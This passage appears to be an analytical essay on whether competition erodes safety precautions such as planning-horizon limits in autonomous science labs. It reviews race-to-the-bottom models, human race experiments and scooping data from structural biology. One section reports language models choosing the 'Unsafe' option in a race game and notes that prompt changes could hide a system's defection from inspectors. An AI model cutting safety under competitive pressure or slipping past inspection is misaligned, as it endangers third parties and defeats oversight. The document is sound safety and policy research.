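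### Does the argument apply to horizon limits?

The usual argument from the alignment tax is that safer systems cost more and competitors choose whichever system is cheaper, so safer systems will stay in use only if the tax is small or every competitor pays it.

The assumption that safety reduces performance is often false for horizon limits today, because most robotic laboratories already plan greedily and long horizons sometimes do worse than short ones, as in Yue and Al Kontar's tests. When long horizons do worse, a limit improves performance, so the alignment tax is negative. InstructGPT also had a negative tax for most uses, since people on average preferred its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. *The case for a negative alignment tax* considers whether alignment might make AI systems more capable in general. The assumption still holds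 for problems where planning further ahead gives better results.

Whether competitors choose the system with the lower alignment tax depends on how easily they can switch. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company that sells access to a language model, because its customers can easily move to another supplier. A laboratory can't replace its robots that easily, but it may be able to change a horizon setting in an afternoon. The choice also depends on which risks people notice. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes that, when people decide whether to take precautions, the danger of being scooped by a faster rival is more salient than the harm the precautions might prevent.

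The conclusion does not apply to work outside a market. Suppose an AI developer uses its own systems for safety research that would normally cost 1% of what the next model costs to develop. An alignment tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which the developer might well accept because no customer is comparing the research system with a rival's. A laboratory that shares all its results and doesn't mind who finishes first might also accept a horizon limit.

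### Two laboratories and one prize

Suppose two equally good laboratories are looking for the same catalyst, and only the first to find it gets a prize. Working alone and without a horizon limit, each would need two years on average, with the same chance of success every week until it finds the catalyst. A horizon limit cuts this weekly chance by a fraction $c$. If $c$ = 30%, a limited laboratory has 70% of the weekly chance of an unlimited one, so it needs 43% more time on average.

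If both hold, each wins half the time. If one defects, the weekly chances are in the proportion 1 to $1-c$, and the defector wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1-c)} = \frac{1}{2-c}$$

With five laboratories, of which four hold, the defector wins with probability $1/(5-4c)$.

| Slowdown $c$ | Defector's chance, two laboratories (50% if both hold) | Defector's chance, five laboratories (20% if all hold) |
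|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 58.8% | 26.3% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

At $c$ = 30%, the defector gains 8.8 percentage points against one rival and 6.3 against four. Relative to its starting chance, however, the gain is 18% against one rival and 32% against four, because the defector overtakes every laboratory that keeps its planning-horizon limit.

A laboratory doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. If the rival has already defected, a laboratory that holds wins only 41.2% of the time, and by defecting it gets back to 50%. That is again a gain of 8.8 points. So it defects in either case if

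$$W \cdot \frac{c}{2(2-c)} > h$$

where $W$ is the value of the prize and $h$ is the private harm that the limit prevents, meaning the expected cost of accidents, lawsuits and ruined equipment to the laboratory itself. For a prize of $10 million, the left side is about $25,000 at $c$ = 1%, $880,000 at 30% and $1.67 million at 50%.

This calculation leaves out harm to other people. For example, a limit with $c$ = 30% might prevent $2 million of expected harm, of which $500,000 would fall on the laboratory. The laboratory defects even though the total harm is more than twice its gain, and its gain is its rival's loss. Legal liability could change the decision by making the laboratory pay for more of the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability would deter developers from deploying unsafe AI even if the worst outcome is human extinction.

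A mandate that binds both laboratories puts them back at even odds, but the average wait for the catalyst still rises from 12 months to about 17. The laboratories might not mind much. If money loses 3% of its value to them per year of waiting, the delay costs each about $60,000, far less than the $880,000 at stake in the decision to defect. They could therefore sensibly support a rule that neither would adopt alone. People who need the catalyst might lose far more from the five-month delay, and the laboratories have no reason to take that loss into account.

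The rule also has to cover every serious competitor. If a third laboratory is not bound by it, that laboratory's chance of winning rises from 33.3% to 41.7%.

### More rivals and closer rivals

The limit carried a fixed penalty in the two-laboratory race, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) lets competitors choose how much safety to give up. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and $\mu$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. This AI works as intended with probability $s$, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1-e$ if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams.

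Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. But it would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$. The two effects balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

and the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With $\mu$ = 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose $s$ = 0.4 and cause a disaster 60% of the time. If enmity is only 0.5, the risk with five teams falls to 20%.

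For a horizon limit, $s$ would stand for how strictly a laboratory keeps to it. A high $\mu$ describes a field where skill and equipment decide most races. Laboratories in such a field would have less reason to drop the limit, because doing so would add little to their chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values as before, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leading team that knows its rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

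This result relies on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) gave the weaker of two teams some chance of winning. Teams that discover they are close still compete harder, but teams that discover they are far apart relax. In races where small leads matter less, this relaxation is stronger, and it is safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own. Most scientific races are probably of this kind. In the catalyst race, even a laboratory that was 30% slower won 41% of the time.

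Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that only the winner's AI can cause harm. Emery and colleagues found that the danger grows when the losers' systems can cause harm too, because teams that are behind cut more corners and each team relies on the others to be careful. This assumption is more realistic for autonomous science systems, since a laboratory that comes second has run its system for just as long as the winner has.

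### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect to lose from AGI on average.

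Firms may race even when they expect a loss, because a firm that drops out is still exposed to a disaster caused by the others. Imagine five firms with equal chances at a prize of 100, and a 50% risk of a disaster that costs each of them 50 and destroys the prize. Each firm can expect 10 from the prize and −25 from the disaster, a total of −15. If one firm drops out and this reduces the risk to 45%, that firm can expect −22.5, so it loses less by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds the same pattern in a model of investment timing and calls it the "suicide region".

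UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the model's three developers work, also draws a hopeful conclusion. If one firm can credibly commit to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The firms may also favour regulation for selfish reasons, since common rules reduce the pressure to keep up. When there are few firms, more resources can even improve safety, because each firm can then invest in both speed and precautions.

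The catalyst race has no such effect, since the gain from defecting was 8.8 points whatever the rival did. Restraint spreads only if a slower competitor changes what the others stand to gain, and the commitment to go slower must be hard to reverse. A laboratory director's announcement that the optimiser will stay greedy would hardly be enough, though a contract with a funder might be.

### How much one laboratory's restraint achieves

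Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the difference between restraint by one laboratory and a rule for all. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three AI laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them puts all three out of business. If they slow down, safety research has more time to catch up.

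The laboratories compete for a prize, and an earlier finish improves the odds without settling the matter. One that finishes a year before two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the danger, added up over the whole period, by at least

$$N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of laboratories, $r$ is the monthly loss from waiting, $\kappa$ measures how strongly finishing early improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values of $N = 3$, $r = 0.25\%$, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Under a rule that sets one speed for all three laboratories, the safety gain only has to offset the loss from waiting, so the threshold is 0.25% a month. Competition therefore makes the laboratories require 33 times as much safety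 gain for each month of delay.

When the three laboratories race, they need 18 months and have a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule most profitable for them lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%. If only one laboratory slows to the pace of that rule, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves.

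These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose $\kappa$ so that the racing laboratories would behave consistently with them. The 69-month figure depends heavily on these inputs and on the assumption that the danger is over once the period ends. The gap between the thresholds is more robust, but it also shrinks when the risk at full speed is lower. At a risk of 25%, racing laboratories demand 6.9 times as much safety per month as the common rule requires.

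Gan's model also suggests that laboratories could respond to a safety measure by going faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and laboratories keep their original speed, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the racing laboratories feel safer and put more computing power into capability, so the risk falls only to 66%. A horizon limit might have a similar side effect if it made each system less worrying and the laboratory then bought more of them.

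### When restraint can last

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other, whereas Gan's laboratories choose one speed and keep it. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate $g$, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can occur only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at a rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate $\beta$. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing at the same rate as safety knowledge, $g$.

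The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, compares with two thresholds:

- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, lasting restraint is impossible. Even if both firms race, their profits grow enough to outweigh the danger.
- Between this and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm would prefer that both pace, but it races if it expects the other to race.
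- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, racing regardless of the circumstances no longer makes sense. A leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of their examples, $\alpha$ = 2, $\beta$ = 1 and $g$ = ½, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which lies between them, so both outcomes are possible. If its rival is determined to race, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 times its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 times by racing. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to make the firm race. The same firm would slow down if it expected its rival to do so too.

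Above the lower threshold, self-interested firms can keep to the safe pace without a regulator, although between the two thresholds they may also end up racing. This partly counters the alignment-tax argument, because a costly precaution can survive competition if every firm fears what would happen without it and can see what the others are doing. Both conditions are doubtful for horizon limits in ordinary science.

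### Competition that rewards safety

Competition can also favour the safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that buy access to the same language model and compete for customers. A travel agency, for example, might use a chatbot that sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. These errors cost the agency money, and it can pay for more safety training to reduce them.

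In Tsoy's model, an agency that makes fewer errors has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Suppose two agencies sell similar trips, each with costs equal to 50% of the highest price any customer would pay. If one cuts its costs to 40%, its profit rises by 78% under Tsoy's formulas, before it pays for the training, and its rival's falls by 25%. Because part of the gain comes from the rival, the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. In a race for discovery, the same incentive to take business from others reduces safety.

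The company that supplies the AI model has a weaker incentive to make it safer. It earns more in fees when its model is safer, but it doesn't receive the full value of the improvement and may invest too little. Competition among buyers of autonomous science systems could therefore lead them to pay for shorter review intervals that catch ruined batches early, and could give suppliers some reason to offer them. But competition would do little to make anyone guard against a remote loss of control, and Tsoy explicitly leaves catastrophes out of the economic model.

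Competition can also slow firms down for a less reassuring reason. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of moving first can push firms to deploy AI prematurely, but firms may also wait so that their rivals run the experiments and take the risks. A laboratory that prefers to learn from its rivals' accidents might keep its horizon limit for a few years, then drop it once the early adopters have come through unharmed.

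### If the prize is an ordinary discovery

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* extends its conclusions to any race with a shared risk of catastrophe and a large prize that only the winner receives. A typical race for a catalyst does not fully have either feature.

A laboratory has less reason to defect when the winner's advantage is smaller. If the laboratory that finds the catalyst first gets 70% of the rewards and the runner-up gets 30%, the gain from defecting at $c$ = 30% falls from 8.8% to 3.5% of the total. A laboratory with a $10 million project would then keep the limit if doing so saved it more than about $350,000 in accidents and wasted work.

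Horizon limits are harder to maintain when the shared danger is smaller. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is then the only outcome, because firms that don't fear the race have no reason to cooperate to avoid it. Retaliation is a weaker deterrent for the same reason. If one laboratory drops its horizon limit and the other does the same, they are back at even odds and find the catalyst sooner, which is a punishment only if they fear what unlimited systems might do. Gan's calibration doesn't work when the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, so it can't be used to predict what laboratories would do in an ordinary race.

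If the danger is negligible, removing the limit does little harm. The difficult case is a danger that is tiny in each laboratory but substantial across all of them. Suppose a system without a planning-horizon limit has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a serious disaster. No laboratory director would give up a discovery to avoid that risk. But if 10,000 laboratories reason the same way, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% a year. Race models with a handful of competitors don't capture this situation, which looks more like pollution than an arms race.

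### Limits that rivals cannot see

In the models so far, each laboratory knows whether the other is keeping its planning-horizon limit. This is unlikely in practice, because a laboratory can't see the settings of a rival's optimiser, and even an inspector could miss a plan that a language model keeps in its notes.

If a laboratory in the catalyst race notices its rival's defection after some delay and then drops its own limit, the defector has an advantage only until then. At $c$ = 30%, the defector gains 0.6 percentage points if the rival notices after one month, 3 points after six months and 5 points after a year, compared with 8.8 points if the rival never notices. With fast detection, even a modest private harm makes keeping the limit worthwhile.

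Fudenberg and Koh studied a similar delay, the time between a firm's internal progress and its public release. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Firms that fear a disaster less must be able to catch each other racing sooner. With the values from their example and a constant danger of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61, where 1 is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. At a danger of 0.6, which is still above the lower threshold, the maximum falls to about 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a firm's internal work could shorten the delay.

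This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous, because the two models concern different knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are. To keep a horizon limit, laboratories need to know whether their rivals comply, and an inspector could confirm that without revealing how close anyone is to a discovery. Gan describes the opposite remedy, in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so there would be no prize for being first and no reason to defect. In practice, publications come late and leave things out, so part of the race would remain.

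A mandate has the same detection problem. A funder that catches half of all violations would need a penalty of about $1.76 million to cancel an $880,000 gain, and one that catches a tenth would need a penalty of $8.8 million, almost the value of the prize.

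## Experiments in which people and language models race

In economic models of races, competitors work out which action benefits them most and then take it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when a precaution slows them down and a rival may skip it. Players either took the precaution and went slower or skipped it and accepted some risk. The choice over planning-horizon limits has the same form, although the game was not about such limits.

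### The rules of the race

Two strangers play online as companies in a technology race. In each round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so races average nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

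The rounds themselves pay a little too. Two Safe players earn 1 point each and two Unsafe players 2 each. If the choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The cost of Unsafe comes only at the end, when the winner (or each tied player) may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is

$$q = q_{\max} \times \frac{\text{Unsafe choices}}{\text{rounds played}}$$

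with a cap $q_{\max}$ of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who loses the race faces no setback at all.

For players who make the same choice throughout, the expected earnings in points are:

| Player's choice, rival's choice | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

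At the 10% cap, playing Unsafe earns more points on average whatever the rival does. At the two higher caps, it is best to match the rival, and both players do far better if both stay Safe. But mutual Safe play is fragile, because a player whose rival always plays Safe can finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize by playing Unsafe once in nine rounds. Even at the 90% cap, this carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player averages about 99 points instead of 59.

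A Safe player is a third slower than an Unsafe one, close to the 30% slowdown in the example of two laboratories looking for a catalyst. In that example, the slower laboratory still won 41% of the time. The game probably exaggerates the temptation to defect, because even the smallest lead decides who wins.

### Personal risk made little difference

Fernández Domingos and Han's two main preregistered predictions were that people would play Safe more often at the 90% cap than at the 60% cap, and that people's taste for risk would affect how often they played Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. In the main regressions, which cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, the average participant chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at the 60% cap and 56.4% at the 90% cap. Taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand by having each person pick one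 of six gambles, did not predict Unsafe play.

The researchers added the 10% cap later, after seeing how the first groups had behaved, and the share of Unsafe play at that cap was 64.0%. This is significantly higher than at the other caps in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for age, sex, nationality and willingness to take risks. The groups also played at different times and differed in composition, with South Africans making up 69% of participants at the 10% cap and 23% at the 60% cap. A sixfold increase in personal risk therefore reduced Unsafe play by perhaps eight percentage points, and possibly by less.

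This casts some doubt on the idea that laboratories will keep a horizon limit if accidents harm them enough. In the catalyst example, a laboratory compared its gain from defecting with the private harm that the limit prevented. The participants' screens showed a similar comparison, with their current setback risk updated every round, but most seem not to have acted on it.

### Reacting to a rival's last move

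Neither prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other explanations of people's choices. Their findings are exploratory and deserve less confidence than a confirmed prediction would.

People played Unsafe more often after their rival had just done so, which is the clearest pattern in the results. In the fullest regression the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. Simpler regressions give coefficients of up to 0.863. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it more later, though this is only marginally significant in the fullest regression (0.217, p < 0.1).

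The result depends somewhat on the statistical model. The coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of model, which gives each pair of players its own baseline level of Unsafe play. The players were strangers with no shared habits before the race, so this baseline may absorb some of their influence on each other. I therefore think the reaction to rivals is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Neither model isolates cause and effect, because every choice also depends on all the earlier ones.

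### Does falling behind make people reckless?

Falling behind is the effect in the paper's title, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the fullest regression, each step of lead lowers the log-odds of an Unsafe choice by 0.296 (p = 0.048). Without the first-round choice in the regression, the figure is 0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). More importantly, these numbers apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients of the fullest regression gives the other cases:

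| Previous round | Change in log-odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.30 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.17 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.21 |

After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again, possibly because people who like playing Unsafe get ahead by doing so. The rules also give trailing players a reason other than fear to play Unsafe. They can't suffer a setback while they stay behind, so Unsafe carries no risk and earns more per round.

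An older experiment is a cleaner test of the same mechanism because luck largely decided who was behind. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, put Norwegian students in groups of three for nine rounds. In each round, a student could stake up to 100 units of experimental money on a lottery with a two-thirds chance of losing the stake and a one-third chance of returning it plus 2.5 times its value. Only the student with the most money in each group at the end won the prize of 600 kroner, about $108 at the time. When students saw the standings after every round, trailing players staked 68.2 units on average, compared with 47.2 for leaders.

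Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Genakos and Pagliero's *Interim Rank, Risk Taking and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* finds that among professionals competing for large rewards, those just behind the leaders take the greatest risks, so small stakes don't explain the whole effect. But *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments*, a study of professional teams, does not find the extra risk-taking that theory predicts from teams that are behind.

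Trailing players can also give up. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 participants raced in pairs to accumulate 16 points of knowledge and could buy 0, 1 or 2 points each round. Players who were level invested most (1.65 points a round in the longer races), leaders somewhat less (1.47) and followers least (0.84). Those who started ahead won about 95% of the time. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001), an earlier patent-race experiment, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and that the gap between rivals mostly did not affect investment in the way theory predicted.

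These games differ in whether a trailing player has to pay to catch up. Followers in Kassab and Xie's game paid for every extra point and lost the money if they still came second, whereas an Unsafe choice costs a trailing player nothing. Dropping a horizon limit looks more like the Unsafe choice. A laboratory that is losing a race may not be able to afford more robots, but it can let the ones it has plan further ahead or run overnight without approval. So I expect trailing laboratories to be more likely than leaders to drop their limits, at least while they still have a chance of winning.

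### Language models in the same race

In an autonomous science system, a language model may make some of the choices that a limit is meant to govern. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study, which uses their human data for comparison.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. The models also responded to the risk cap in quite different ways. For five of them, Pham and colleagues give the percentage of Unsafe choices at each cap over whole races. The theoretical row comes from a model of a population in which strategies spread when they earn more:

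| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People (from round two) | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply to risk, playing Unsafe on nearly every decision when the risk was low and on almost none when it was high. This is the best joint policy for two players who never switch actions, because mutual restraint earns more than mutual Unsafe play once the cap exceeds about 13%.

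GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but its behaviour was different. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, with 48% of the total weight in a statistical model of their choices, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5's 51% is similar to the figure for people, but a model that plays against its own copy will often match its rival without reacting to it. Pham and colleagues warn of this problem with Opus 5. People also varied more. The researchers grouped races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people. Every race by Opus 5 fell into two of them.

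Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. The payoffs and prompt length changed along with the group size, so this isn't a clean test of the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous. With no personality in its prompt, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it played Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%).

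Changing the description in the prompt from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the models' Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to Unsafe play. A laboratory could therefore make its system much more or less likely to defect by adding a sentence to the prompt, and an inspector who checked only the optimiser's settings would miss the change.

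The models may not have understood the race well. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changes the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. Larger models would probably do better. Still, these results come from particular models and prompts, so they are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a real limit in a laboratory.

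### When rivals are organisations and compliance is hidden

The human experiment is more informative about laboratories, but its prize was £2 and its buttons were labelled Safe and Unsafe. A director deciding whether an optimiser may plan five experiments ahead has much more to gain and sees no such label, and both differences probably make it easier to defect. Every participant had a rival, and Unsafe paid more per round anyway, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play competition caused.

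The risk differs too. In the game, all the harm fell on the player who caused it, and only if that player won or tied. An accident with an autonomous science system can happen to the laboratory that comes second, which should make trailing laboratories more careful than trailing players. But much of the harm from a system that escapes control would fall on other people, which gives laboratories less reason to be careful. I don't know which effect is stronger.

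The largest difference is that participants saw the other player's choice, progress and accumulated risk after each round, whereas laboratories can't see each other's planning horizons and so can't copy a defection directly. Laboratories do see who publishes first, and that may be enough to prompt them to defect. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) found that feedback about the winners' decisions increased excessive risk-taking in tournaments, as did a larger number of contestants. In their 2012 experiment, students in tournaments staked more when they saw the standings every round than when they saw them and set their stakes only every third round (55.8 against 47.2 units over the first six rounds). Without a tournament, students staked less when they had feedback and set their stakes every round.

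A fast discovery is a poor signal of defection, because a rival may have been lucky. Suppose two laboratories always copy what they believe the other did last, and each misreads the other 10% of the time. In the long run, each will defect half the time, because a misreading is as likely to start a round of defection as to end one. People seem to handle misreadings better than strict copying would. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) studied repeated games in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither does. It found that cooperation survived even when each player got only a noisy, private signal of what the other had done. Players adjusted by becoming more lenient. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2008), however, players earned less as the signals got worse.

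The benefit of making the signals public depends on the stakes. *Private Monitoring Revisited* reports that people cooperated more with public signals than with private ones only when cooperation was costly and brought too little benefit. A horizon limit on a hard planning problem is a similar case, because the limit greatly reduces performance and the danger seems remote to each laboratory. Published inspections would then be most useful where laboratories are most tempted to lift the limit. But participants in these experiments got a signal after every round, while a laboratory might learn something about a rival's methods only once or twice a year.

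Organisations may also react more slowly than individuals. A laboratory that wants to drop a limit may need a safety committee, a funder and the people who run the robots to agree. In the race game, one person could answer a rival's Unsafe move within two minutes, without consulting anyone or breaking a promise. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring and liability to the game, which would make it more like the conditions in which a laboratory would have to keep a horizon limit.

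## What laboratories, companies and funders gain from speed

The players in the race experiment competed for £2, and the winner took all of it. Scientists have far more at stake, but one who comes second usually still gets some of the credit, which should make it easier to accept a precaution that slows the work. Companies that run experiments for customers sell speed directly. A public funder often pays several of the laboratories in a race and gets the discovery no matter which one makes it.

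### Coming second in structural biology

Scientists are "scooped" when a rival publishes their discovery first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much this hurts structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Each molecule's shape has one right answer, so two teams can do the same project without knowing it. Journals require both to upload their results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which hides each result until about the date of publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams uploaded the same structure before either could see the other's. The winner was the team whose structure became public first. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

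Both teams had already finished their experiments, so their papers differed mainly in which came out first. The later paper received 21% fewer citations and was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, though it still got 44% of the pair's total citations. Much of the citation loss came from where the later paper was published, because editors prefer novel results. When both papers appeared in the same journal, the gap was only 4%.

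These numbers remove most of the incentive to drop the limit in the catalyst race between two laboratories. Dropping a limit that reduced a laboratory's speed by 30% raised its chance of winning by 8.8 percentage points. If the winner gets 56% of the credit and the loser 44%, that increase is worth only about 1% of the total credit. An academic laboratory might well give up that 1% to avoid a few ruined experiments.

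### Why a modest penalty still matters

Scientists expect the consequences of being scooped to be much worse. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, and then that a rival had scooped it in the journal *Science*. Most real projects are less promising, so Hill and Stein also selected the races in the archive that most resembled the imaginary one.

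| | All races in the archive | Most similar races | What scientists expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting scooped before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of publishing after a scoop | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 21% | 14% | 59% |

Multiplying the chance of a scoop by the citations lost gives a rough measure of the threat. The scientists' answers imply an average loss of about 16%, while the archive implies about 1% or less. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025). The scientists may have had a broader kind of scoop in mind, such as a paper on a related question about the same protein, which the archive wouldn't record as a race. But people act on what they expect, and the scientists expect the winner to get 71% of the citations. At that split, dropping the limit in the catalyst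 race is worth 3.7% of the credit instead of 1%.

Losing a race also affects a scientist's later career. Scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work and were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures five years later. The citation loss was 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. A doctoral student with one project therefore has more reason to fear a delay than the head of the laboratory, who has several.

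Reputation also affects how citations are divided. When a well-known team beat a little-known one, it received 65% of their combined citations, but a little-known team that won received only 46%. Losing therefore lowered either team's share by 11 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the little-known team's winning share and about a sixth of the well-known team's. Established laboratories could probably accept a horizon limit more easily and set an example, but their younger rivals would take a larger risk by following it.

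All these races ended after both teams had finished. A laboratory slowed by a horizon limit would more often learn mid-project that its rival had succeeded. Hill and Stein also looked at such cases, though they interpret them cautiously because only determined teams carry on after a scoop. The citation gap in these cases was 28%. The scooped teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit their data after collecting it, and used the time to add structures or write about what the protein does. Some also used the winner's published structure to work out their own. So a team that loses partway through can still salvage much of its work, at least in a field where the winner's result helps the loser finish.

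### What scientists do to avoid it

A second study, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), gives the closest evidence on whether competition makes scientists drop a precaution that takes time. It estimated each protein's potential, meaning the number of citations a scientist could have predicted before starting, and compared proteins at the 90th percentile with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality means how well the proposed shape fits the measurements, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper.

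Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of important proteins are of poorer quality simply because those proteins are harder to work on. They looked at structural-genomics groups, which the US government funds to cover a wide variety of protein shapes. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's, so publishing first matters less to them. If difficulty explained the poor quality, the quality of these groups' structures should have fallen just as much for important proteins, but it fell less.

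Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Those who thought they had more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality-control checks. A review interval causes the same kind of delay as a quality-control check. If scientists skip checks that protect their own results, they will probably be at least as willing to skip a review that mostly protects other people.

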